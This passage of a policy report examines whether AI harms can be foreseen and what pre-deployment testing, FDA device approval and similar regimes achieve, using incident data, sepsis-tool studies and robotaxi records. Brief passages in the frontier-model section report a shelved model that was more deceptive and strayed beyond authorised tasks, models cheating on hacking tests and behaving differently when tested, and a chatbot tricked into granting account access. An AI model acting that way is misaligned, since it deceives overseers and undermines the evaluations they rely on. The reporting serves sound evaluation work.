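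Deliberate misuse, including scams, propaganda and cyberattacks, accounted for 43% of all 9,001 incidents, close to the two-fifths that Li and colleagues found for generative AI. It accounted for only 8% of the 1,901 incidents, largely because reports of misuse often don't name the company whose system the culprit used. The remaining incidents in each group (57% and 92%) mostly involved systems that people used roughly as intended, though they also include some attacks, such as one in which hackers got Meta's support chatbot to give them access to Instagram accounts. An assessment limited to a system's intended use would therefore miss a large share of recorded harm. But misuse is often easy to imagine, such as the use of a cloned voice in a scam.

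### Reactions that testing a system cannot show

A stronger argument against foresight is that harm depends not only on what a system does but also on how people react to it. Users come to trust it, applicants learn what it rewards, and criminals look for its weak points. None of them has a reason to change until the system is in use, so examining the system alone cannot reveal what they will do.

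Suppose a bank's fraud filter stops 90 of every 100 scams in a test on last year's cases. Scammers then notice which ten get through and copy them, and soon the filter stops hardly any. The test result was correct, but only for scammers who had not yet responded to the filter. Statisticians call this distribution shift. It fits Parson's point that control works least well where the risk depends heavily on people's responses.

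If the argument is right, many harms should arise from people's behaviour, and companies should be worse at anticipating these than other harms. Allmendinger and colleagues recorded where each harm first arose. The table leaves out seven incidents whose risk the company had disclosed beforehand and then dropped.

| Where the harm first arose | Incidents | Risk disclosed neither before nor after |
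|---|---|---|
| In the system's own output or behaviour | 1,107 | 44% |
| In how people used or met the system | 472 | 58% |
| In wider effects, for example on jobs or the news | 315 | 60% |

The data modestly support both predictions. About 58% of these harms began with the system itself, where a tester could at least have looked for the fault. The other 42% began with people or society, and their true share is probably higher because this sample contains so little misuse.

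But people's reactions can be predictable even when they can't be inferred from the system itself. In February 2016 Tesla was warning investors about unsafe reliance on its driver assistance, and it had disclosed the relevant risk before 93% of its recorded incidents. Nobody needed to inspect the software to expect such reliance, because people tend to stop watching a machine that usually works. So the argument holds against an assessment that examines only the model, or where no similar products exist. It is much weaker against an assessment that also draws on experience with similar products.

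### Why harms look predictable afterwards

Readers of an incident report already know which of the many possible harms occurred, and this makes the harm look more predictable than it was. Incident databases also leave out the warnings that came to nothing. Suppose an assessor lists 50 possible harms and three of them occur. In hindsight the assessor seems to have foreseen all three, but beforehand the company had no way of telling them apart from the 47 false alarms.

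Harms seem more predictable when they are described more loosely, but a forecast is useful only if it is specific enough to suggest a precaution. When Allmendinger and colleagues sorted risks into seven broad groups instead of 24 types, the share that companies had disclosed neither before nor after fell from 50% to 42%. It fell to 26% when any mention of harm from AI counted. Similarly, many people had predicted that AI agents might one day break into other companies' computers, but probably nobody had predicted that 1,200 of OpenAI's agents would organise themselves on a message board.

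Robodebt largely avoids this problem because the legal advice dates from 2014. Later remarks are weaker evidence. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the scheme's data for the inquiry, said afterwards that its break with long-standing policy "should have been obvious from the start". But when he first warned about averaging in 2017, he found it hard to believe the government was doing it, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

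### Forecasts that could turn out wrong

Researchers could settle whether harms can be foreseen by registering forecasts before launch and scoring them later. A regulator could choose 200 systems about to go into use. For each, forecasters would name up to ten harms, say whom each would affect, and estimate the probability of its happening within two years. People who had not seen the forecasts would then look for harm, using sampled case files as well as news reports.

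A common way to score such forecasts is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the harm happens and 0 if it doesn't, and then average the results. Lower scores are better. Suppose two of ten listed harms occur. A forecaster who gave every harm a 20% chance scores 0.16, while one who gave 70% to the two that occurred and 5% to the rest scores 0.02. The regulator would also have to count the harms that happened but were on nobody's list.

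Assigning the systems at random to different groups of forecasters would show which methods work. One group could be the developers alone, another could use a tool such as RiskLens, and a third could include people the systems will affect. If no group predicted harms better than someone who looked up how often each harm had occurred in similar systems, most of the effort in detailed assessments would be hard to justify as prediction.

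A good forecast can also prevent the harm it predicts, and would then look like a false alarm. To avoid this, forecasters could give probabilities for the system exactly as designed, and the regulator could keep the forecasts sealed and score separately any system the developer later changed. But it would be wrong for the regulator to keep a warning of deaths sealed for two years, so the most serious forecasts would have to go to the developer at once, which would make them the hardest to score.

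## How much testing before deployment can prove

A developer who foresees a harm can test for it. If the tests don't find the harm, it is probably uncommon, at least under the test conditions. How uncommon the developer can conclude it is depends on the number of tests, and a system that millions of people use needs a very large number.

### The arithmetic of rare harms

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice with probability p each time somebody uses it. The chance that n independent tests all produce no dangerous advice is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance equals 0.05 when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this value of p the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 such series of tests would produce no dangerous advice.

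If a chatbot gives no dangerous answers in 10,000 tests, the 95% upper bound on its rate of dangerous answers is 0.03%. At that rate, a chatbot used 10 million times a day would give 3,000 dangerous answers a day. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't establish that. A small lender can learn much more about its model from the same number of clean tests, because the model makes far fewer decisions.

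| Clean tests | Upper bound on failure rate | Harms possible in 10 million daily uses | Harms possible among 5,000 loan applicants a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 a day | 15 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 a day | 1.5 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 30 a day | 0.015 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 a day | 0.0005 |

To show that it should expect no more than one harm, a developer needs to run three times as many tests as there will be uses, without seeing any harm. Common faults are much easier to find. A fault that affects one use in 100 has less than one chance in 20,000 of going undetected in 1,000 tests.

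The bound also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If a tester writes 100 questions and rewords each one 100 times, the 10,000 tests may provide little more evidence than 100, so the system could still give 300,000 dangerous answers a day. The bound further assumes that graders recognise every bad answer. If they spot only half, it doubles to 6/n.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. The developer will usually repair the fault and run the tests again. The second run needs new questions, because a clean result on the old ones proves little after the developer has adjusted the system to pass them.

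### What robotaxi mileage shows

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

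Once deaths occur, the distances become much longer. Measuring a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it, or around 500 years of driving by the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no developer could prove its cars safe enough before release by test-driving alone. They recommended simulations, pilot studies and rules that change as evidence comes in.

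By June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's simplest case. The company reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is about three crashes instead of 58, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

But the figure combines deaths with serious injuries, and deaths alone are harder to judge. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a fleet with half the human death rate would need to drive about 1.1 billion miles, roughly four times Waymo's total, to have an 80% chance of showing the improvement.

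An independent study also found that Waymo's robotaxis crashed less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as the exception, although Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there. The two counts may cover different periods or kinds of crash.

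Waymo's safety record is probably the best that any AI system has for a rare harm, and it comes from deployment. Every mile in that record exposed other road users to the cars. If regulators had demanded this evidence before allowing driverless cars onto public roads, Waymo could not have collected it.

### Why a measured result may not carry over

Inferring safety from miles driven without accidents assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes, as the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Waymo's record applies to certain roads. Its comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, and its cities get hardly any snow. Analysts also note that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Familiar roads can also change. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly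 4,000 robotaxis after some had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

Distribution shift can also happen because a system is used on a different mix of people from the one in the test. Suppose a lending model makes mistakes on 2% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones. If 5% of the test cases are self-employed, the overall error rate is 2.9%. A lender whose applicants are 40% self-employed will see an error rate of 9.2% with the same model.

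The tester could have prevented this surprise by reporting the two error rates separately, so that the lender could recalculate the total for its own customers. Separate rates don't help if applicants of the same kind start to behave differently, for instance if a recession makes self-employed borrowers default more often.

Sometimes the system itself causes the shift. A prediction is performative if it changes what it predicts. Before deployment, a tester runs a model with settings θ on data from a distribution D. Once the model is in use, the data come from a distribution D(θ) that depends on the model. The test therefore measures the average error on D, but people are affected by the average error on D(θ).

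Interest rates can make a wrong prediction come true. Suppose a borrower has a 10% chance of defaulting at the normal rate. The model wrongly predicts 15%, so the lender charges more, and the higher payments raise that chance to 15%. Anyone who later compares the model's predictions with actual defaults will find it accurate, even though its mistake made the borrower worse off. To discover the mistake, the lender would have to offer the normal rate to some randomly chosen applicants with the same score. Earnest's scorecard set interest rates, so it could have had this effect.

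Updates cause a simpler problem, because a test result applies only to the version tested. Suppose a developer releases a new version every month and runs 10,000 clean tests on each. After a year it has 120,000 clean tests, but if an update can change anything, only the last 10,000 count for the current version. The bound is 12 times higher than it would be if all 120,000 counted.

Tests of an earlier version keep some of their value if the developer can show which parts of the system an update did not change. Aviation regulators similarly rely on evidence about an aircraft's design as well as on test flights. Waymo assesses each software release before using it and later uses its crash figures to check those assessments.

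### What benchmarks leave out

Most tests of AI models are benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that a model performs by itself. They leave out the people who will use the model and the organisation that will deploy it. To study how much this matters for children, Jiao, Chen and colleagues collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed or could have harmed children, and assigned each a main cause (*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, 2026).

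| Main cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People, organisations or the setting in which they used the system | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's own behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

The paper's data don't fully support its title, because the researchers did not record whether any of these systems had passed a benchmark. They also call their findings on causes provisional, since the coders agreed only moderately about the causes. Many incidents had several causes. At a high school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The researchers attributed this to the model, but the harm also depended on a procedure that sent police without anyone checking the alarm.

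Testing before deployment can catch some failures of context. Snap, for example, added a chatbot to an app with many young users, and the chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues class this mainly as a failure of context, but Snap could have found it before launch by testing the chatbot with such an account.

Other harms build up slowly. A child can become dependent on a companion chatbot over weeks of conversation without any single answer breaking a rule, so a test that grades one answer at a time would miss the problem. The study therefore gives good reason to test the whole product with realistic users, but less reason to oppose testing before deployment.

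### A randomised trial in child protection

The most convincing way to learn how a system affects people is to compare those it affects with similar people it doesn't. Grimon and Mills (2026) did this in *Better Together?* with a child protection algorithm in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers discuss reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. The algorithm scored each child from 1 to 20 on how likely they were to be removed from home and placed in foster care within two years, based mostly on the family's history with the agency.

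The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children. It randomly assigned each household either to a group whose scores the team could see or to a comparison group whose scores were hidden. A child who was reported again stayed in the same group. This kept the two groups largely separate, although changes in family structure made the score available for 80 children in the comparison group. The workers could ignore the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where they had access to it.

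Grimon and Mills measured the results using statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after each child entered the trial. The agency's own records would have been a poorer measure, because they depend partly on whom the agency chooses to visit. The researchers' harm index combines six kinds of hospital visit that can point to abuse or neglect. The table shows the index and three of its components. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the algorithm had no effect.

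| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.05 | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions per 100 children | 16.6 | −3.4 (21%) | 0.068 |
| High-priority admissions per 100 children | 54.3 | −6.9 (13%) | 0.112 |
| Visits with a maltreatment diagnosis per 100 children | 1.2 | −0.2 (16%) | 0.585 |

The index fell by about a ninth of the difference in the index between children who were removed to foster care during the trial and those who were not. All six components fell, but none of these drops was statistically significant by itself at the usual 0.05 threshold. The drop in the index was only just significant, and although the researchers had chosen the six components in advance, they had not specified the index. The trial is therefore moderately good evidence that the algorithm helped in this county. The county's population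 is 92% white, and the sample included only about 170 Black children, so the results for Black children are much less certain. Diagnosed maltreatment was too rare for even a trial of this size to show whether the algorithm affected it.

A test on old cases could have shown how well the algorithm predicts which children will be removed from home, but not what social workers would do with its predictions. Given one child who was later removed and one who was not, the algorithm scored the first higher about 76% of the time. In the trial, social workers investigated no more families than before, and did not favour children with high scores when choosing whom to investigate. The score seems to have saved them from piecing together a family's history, which left more attention for the new allegation. Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm would have done worse by itself, though they could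 not test this for legal and practical reasons.

The trial was itself a deployment, because the scores influenced decisions about real families. But the comparison group went through the old procedure at the same time, so the researchers could separate the algorithm's effect from everything else that changed during the pandemic. The county would have learned less from an ordinary launch, which would also have exposed more families to the algorithm.

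### What tests of frontier models caught in 2026

Tests for dangerous abilities are more informative when the model succeeds than when it fails, because one success shows that the model can do the task. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute reports that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The testers had not planted a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

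*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The calculation used for clean tests can also set a lower limit on a success rate, and here it gives 95% confidence that the model succeeds more than 78% of the time under those conditions.

The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result shows what the models can do to an undefended network, but it doesn't show what a customer could do with the public version.

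The institute published the result on 1 December. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. The public therefore learned the result only after the launch, even if the institute ran the tests earlier. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* shows that it has examined other models before release, including OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and an early version of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in 2025.

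GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence than the successes of its successors. The institute has found that models can do more when testers let them use more computing power, so a model that fails under one limit may succeed under a higher one. It also found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability, so testers need to read how a model reached its answer before counting a success. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

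In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in its own alignment tests (tests of whether a model does what its developer intends). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do (cited in Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

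This is the clearest case in 2026 of a pre-release test keeping a model from the public, and no law required OpenAI to act on the result. It supports Lyons's argument that companies can police themselves, but OpenAI set the standard and judged whether the model met it. Outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether a competitor would have released it.

### What a clean result justifies

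A clean test result supports a claim about one version of a system, on cases like those in the test, for harms that the testers could recognise. This is enough to decide how large a first release should be. After 10,000 clean tests, a developer can expect no more than about three harms in the next 10,000 uses. If those uses are also clean, it can expect no more than about three in the next 20,000. If every step is clean, doubling the total each time would bring it to about 10 million after ten steps, with no more than about three harms expected in any step.

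This schedule depends on somebody noticing each harm before the next step begins, so it works better for a chatbot's medical advice than for student loans, where defaults can take years. It doesn't work for a harm that is unacceptable even once, such as help with a biological weapon. The developer then needs evidence that the model lacks the ability or that its safeguards will withstand a determined attacker, and harmless conversations with ordinary users don't provide evidence of either.

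A clean result also doesn't justify ending monitoring or applying the same bound to a new version or a different group of users. A bad result can justify a firmer decision. For example, a lender that finds a large unexplained gap between Black and white applicants in a test on old applications has enough reason to hold the model back, even if it can't say exactly how many people the model would have harmed.

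## What approval before sale has achieved in medicine

Since 1938, American drug companies have had to satisfy the FDA before selling a new drug, and makers of new high-risk medical devices have had to do the same since 1976. Medicine therefore has a long record of assessment by an outside authority before sale, which now includes more than 1,600 AI devices.

### How a drug gets approved

After the animal tests, a company tests a new drug on people in three phases. In phase 1, 20 to 100 volunteers take it so researchers can find a safe dose. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it, which gives a first idea of whether it works. Phase 3 usually involves 300 to 3,000 patients. Researchers typically assign them at random to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment.

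According to rough FDA figures, 70% of drugs pass phase 1, a third of those pass phase 2, and 25–30% of those pass phase 3. About 6% pass all three, although a company had considered each drug promising enough to pay for trials.

Until 1962 a company had to show only that its drug was safe. Congress changed this after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. Companies now also need "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug works. The FDA applied the new standard to drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938, and by 1984 it had judged 2,225 products effective and 1,051 ineffective. Doctors had prescribed many of the ineffective ones for years, and that experience had not shown that they didn't work.

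Trials still miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular injury, the drug could still injure one patient in 1,000. Companies must therefore report serious side effects after a drug goes on sale. Millions of people took the painkiller Vioxx between 1999, when it went on sale, and 2004, when its maker withdrew it after a further trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

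### Three routes for devices

The rules for devices are looser than those for drugs and depend on risk. Many simple devices need no review, and the others reach the market by one of three routes.

| Route | What the maker must show | Clinical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval, for the highest-risk devices | The device itself is safe and effective | Usually trials on patients |
| De Novo, for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk | General rules, plus special ones for this kind of device, can keep it safe and effective | Often a clinical study |
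| 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the law | The device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale | Often none, or a test on old records |

A device that has come through De Novo can then serve as the model for later 510(k) applications.

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs. Of the 1,451 devices authorised by the end of 2025, 76% were for radiology. The true total is higher, because the FDA finds the devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms.

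Nearly all of these devices came through the 510(k) route, which doesn't require makers to test a device on new patients, as Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. People often call them "FDA-approved", but for most of them the FDA has only accepted that they resemble a device already on sale.

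### A sepsis tool that the FDA reviewed

Some software for detecting sepsis went through review and some did not, so comparing the two shows what review adds. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that kills nearly 270,000 Americans a year. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use programs that scan patients' records and alert staff.

Prenosis got De Novo authorisation for the first AI sepsis tool in April 2024. Two years later, the FDA cleared a tool from Bayesian Health as substantially equivalent to it. The FDA's clearance documents (2026) show that tools can count as equivalent despite large differences in how they are used. Prenosis's tool rates a patient once, after a doctor suspects sepsis, using up to 22 pieces of information, while Bayesian's continuously monitors every adult in the hospital using 115 pieces. The FDA accepted that these differences raised no new questions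 of safety or effectiveness. But monitoring everyone is harder, because only about 3% of the patients in Bayesian's study had sepsis, and a small error rate among the rest produces many false alarms.

The study covered 7,732 hospital visits, and physicians reviewed every possible case of sepsis. The tool caught 185 of 233 cases, or 79.4%, and gave no alert in 89.5% of the other visits. Of its 1,895 alerts, 221 were right, or about one in nine. The study plan required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to exceed 80% on both measures. The lower end for cases caught was 74.2%, so the tool missed the target. The FDA cleared it anyway, citing its overall performance.

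A company has less reason to meet a target that the regulator can waive. But the company had set the target beforehand and the FDA published the result, so outsiders can see the failure and judge the decision. They can't do this with OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra or Anthropic's decision to release Fable 5.

The FDA clearance also came years after hospitals began using Bayesian's software on patients. The company launched in 2021 and by 2022 had published studies involving about 750,000 patients, according to MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health’s Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026).

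### A sepsis model that spread without review

Epic Systems, which supplies medical-records software to many American hospitals, released a model to predict sepsis in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it without FDA review. The first large independent test came three years later. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

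Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. About one alert in eight was right. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis it caught had not received antibiotics promptly, and these were the patients for whom an alert could have made the most difference. The model scored a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

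Epic had reported much better results. One of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which are a poor guide to when a patient falls ill (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Bayesian, by contrast, had to agree on a definition of sepsis with the FDA before clearance.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing* (2024) explains that in a later study of 77,000 patients, Epic's model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when researchers counted its predictions from the whole hospital stay, but did worse on early predictions. The model's inputs included doctors' orders, so its predictions partly reflected what the doctors already suspected.

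In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, with each version set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Measure, range across the four systems | Original | Version 2 |
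|---|---|---|
| How often it ranks a patient with sepsis above one without | 65–84% | 82–92% |
| Share of flagged visits that involved sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version is clearly better, and outside criticism may have helped to improve it. But more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. The hospitals in the 2026 study had also come to depend on sepsis alerts, so the researchers could not switch them off to test both versions silently. This fits Collingridge's argument that a technology becomes hard to change once people depend on it.

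Bayesian's cleared tool may not be more accurate than Epic's second version. Roughly 19% of the visits it flagged involved sepsis, which is within the range for Epic's tool, although Bayesian's caught a larger share of sepsis cases. The studies used different hospitals and definitions, so they don't show which tool is better. The study of Epic's model also didn't measure whether alerts saved lives.

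### What the 2026 guidance exempts

In 2016 Congress decided that software for advising doctors is not a medical device, and so needs no FDA review, if it meets four conditions. It may not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as a single laboratory result. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing their judgement. The professional must be able to check the basis of a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

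The FDA interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it issued on 6 January and replaced on 29 January. Software that gives one specific answer still fails the third condition, but the FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

| No FDA review expected | FDA review still applies |
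|---|---|
| Estimating the risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking and test results | Predicting heart trouble in the next 24 hours |
| Suggesting an antibiotic from symptoms and medical history | Also diagnosing the infection from spectroscopy data |
| Drafting a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Analysing the image itself |

Software for urgent uses stays under review because a doctor in a hurry has no time to check its reasoning and is more likely to follow it anyway. The FDA's guidance lists sepsis alarms among the devices, so the agency considers tools like Epic's subject to its oversight. The listing does not remove those that hospitals already use.

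The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), does not see the change as a fundamental move towards deregulation. But the National Law Review observes that the guidance doesn't explain how the FDA will judge whether only one answer is appropriate. In practice the software's maker will judge this first, much as New York employers decide whether the city's hiring law covers them. The FDA also issued the guidance without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size.

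Software that advises patients directly does not qualify for this exemption, though the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products.

### Changing a device after clearance

A maker that significantly changes a cleared device normally has to apply again. This rule suits a hip implant better than a machine-learning system, whose maker may want to retrain it every few months. The FDA therefore lets makers submit a predetermined change control plan, which it reviews with the original application. The maker can then carry out the planned changes without a new application for each one, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

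The plan has three parts, according to StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*. The maker describes the changes it intends to make. It sets out a protocol for developing and testing them, including the results a new version must achieve. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will control the risks.

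Suppose the maker of a sepsis tool plans to retrain it every year on records from more hospitals. The plan might require each new version to catch at least 80% of sepsis cases in a fixed set of records never used for training, with false alarms in no more than 10% of other visits. Only versions that meet both requirements can go straight to hospitals. Using the tool on children would require a new application, because the plan covers only retraining for adults.

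If a plan let each version be one percentage point worse than the one before, ten updates could reduce the share of cases caught from 85% to 75% without breaking the plan. Comparing every version with the one the FDA cleared would prevent this. The maker also needs fresh test records from time to time.

Bayesian's tool has no such plan, according to the FDA's database entry. The company can make minor changes and document them, but a major change needs another application. Its last application took almost 14 months from submission to decision. Such a long wait discourages useful repairs as well as harmful changes, which is the best argument for agreeing on changes in advance.

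### Recalls of AI devices

Lee and colleagues checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall records in November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). A recall may mean correcting a device's software rather than removing the device. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. Makers had begun 79 of the 182 recalls (43%) within a year of clearance, about twice the rate that earlier research had found for all 510(k) devices.

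Part of that difference may come from the devices' ages. Many AI devices were new in 2024, so any recall so far had to be early. Tracking each device from its clearance gives a fairer measure, by which 3.4% had a recall within one year and 8.2% within five.

Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They adjusted for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. But they took validation status from public summaries, and a maker may have tested a device without reporting it there. The health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

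A second study found a weaker link. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024, of which 43 had a recall. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference.

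Together, the studies make it likely that clinical tests before sale prevent some recalls. They can't show how safe the devices are, because a recall happens only after someone notices a fault. A faulty device that nobody monitors may never be recalled. Epic's original model had no clearance, so it could not have appeared in either study, no matter how many cases it missed.

Lee and colleagues suggest requiring tests on new patients, or granting clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. An expiring clearance would work like a staged release, because the maker could sell the device while gathering the evidence needed to keep selling it. This would work only if the FDA were willing to let a popular device's clearance lapse.

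### When approval blocks a lawsuit

In 1996 a doctor was widening Charles Riegel's blocked artery when the balloon on a Medtronic catheter burst, and Riegel needed emergency surgery. He and his wife sued, arguing that the catheter's design and label were defective. But the catheter had gone through premarket approval, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court rejected their claims by eight votes to one. Federal law bars states from imposing device safety requirements that differ from or add to the FDA's, and the Court held that a jury's verdict against the design would impose such a requirement.

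Despite the bar, a patient can still sue a maker that broke the FDA's requirements. In 1996 the Court also allowed a lawsuit over a 510(k) device, because the FDA had checked the device's similarity to an older one, not its safety. Most makers of AI devices can therefore still be sued. Most makers of brand-name drugs can also be sued over inadequate warnings, because drug law has no equivalent clause, as the Court decided in 2009.

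Where FDA approval bars injury claims, assessment before sale partly replaces liability instead of adding to it. Suppose a device injures nobody in its trial but later hurts 300 of its 100,000 users. If the maker followed the FDA's rules, most of the 300 could recover nothing from the maker, which would then have less reason to look for the fault. Schwartzstein and Shleifer recommend this protection from liability for some products, and its value depends on how much the regulator's review can detect.

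An injured patient may sue the doctor instead. For *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed ten physicians. The physicians considered their own clinical judgement the best protection against legal risk, but worried that they and their colleagues would defer to an AI system in a busy hospital. If the law shields the maker, people who did not design the system could bear more of the cost of its mistakes.

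The bar on suing in Riegel's case came from the wording of one statute. A legislature that creates an approval regime for AI can still allow lawsuits, and Shavell's model suggests it usually should, provided victims are likely enough to sue.

### Which parts carry over to other AI systems

Setting a target before the test would work well for a lending scorecard. The regulator and the lender could agree on the largest acceptable gap between groups, test the model on recent applications, and publish the result even if the regulator waived the target. A change control plan would also suit a lender that controls its own updates. Earnest could have agreed beforehand which variables it might add and which tests each new version would have to pass.

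Clearing a product because it resembles an earlier one would be a poor approach to copy for AI. If Earnest's 2019 model replicated earlier lending decisions, as Massachusetts alleges, a regulator that checked only for resemblance could have cleared the model along with any bias in those decisions.

One central test is not enough, even for a single medical use. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the second version of Epic's prediction model needed an alert threshold of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, on a scale from 0 to 100. Approving one threshold for every hospital would have caused missed cases at some and needless alarms at others. Approving a learning system therefore has to include a check at each place that deploys it, which the provider can't do alone.

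Drug-style trials depend most on a fixed product with a defined use. A trial needs a particular group of people, an outcome to measure and something to compare the product with. A general-purpose model has none of these until someone chooses a task for it. By September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

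In August the FDA asked for advice on how to assess generative AI medical devices and received more than 500 comments, many of them conflicting, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The agency suggested sorting the devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong answer could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports that approach but wants it refined, according to *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026).

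A regulator could sort AI uses by how independently the system acts and how serious the consequences could be, to help decide which uses need the most evidence. It could then assess a product that uses a general model for one task, such as summarising a patient's records before discharge, and compare its errors with those of doctors. But the product's maker would need a contract that stopped the developer from changing the model without notice, or would have to repeat the test after every update.

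## What advance checks have achieved in aviation and finance

A trial can't measure how often an airliner will crash, as it can measure a drug's effects on 3,000 patients, because crashes are too rare. Aviation regulators therefore approve an aircraft largely by examining how engineers designed it. Financial regulators seldom approve software. Instead, they expect banks to check their own models and require brokers to limit what a trading program can do.

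### One failure in a billion flight hours

An American aircraft maker needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for each new design. The process has up to eight phases, according to *Aircraft Certification* (Sovero, 2026). The maker and the FAA agree on which safety rules apply and how the maker will show that the design meets each one. The maker then supplies calculations and the results of laboratory and flight tests. The factory and each finished aircraft need separate approvals. If a dangerous fault appears later, the FAA can ground every aircraft of that type.

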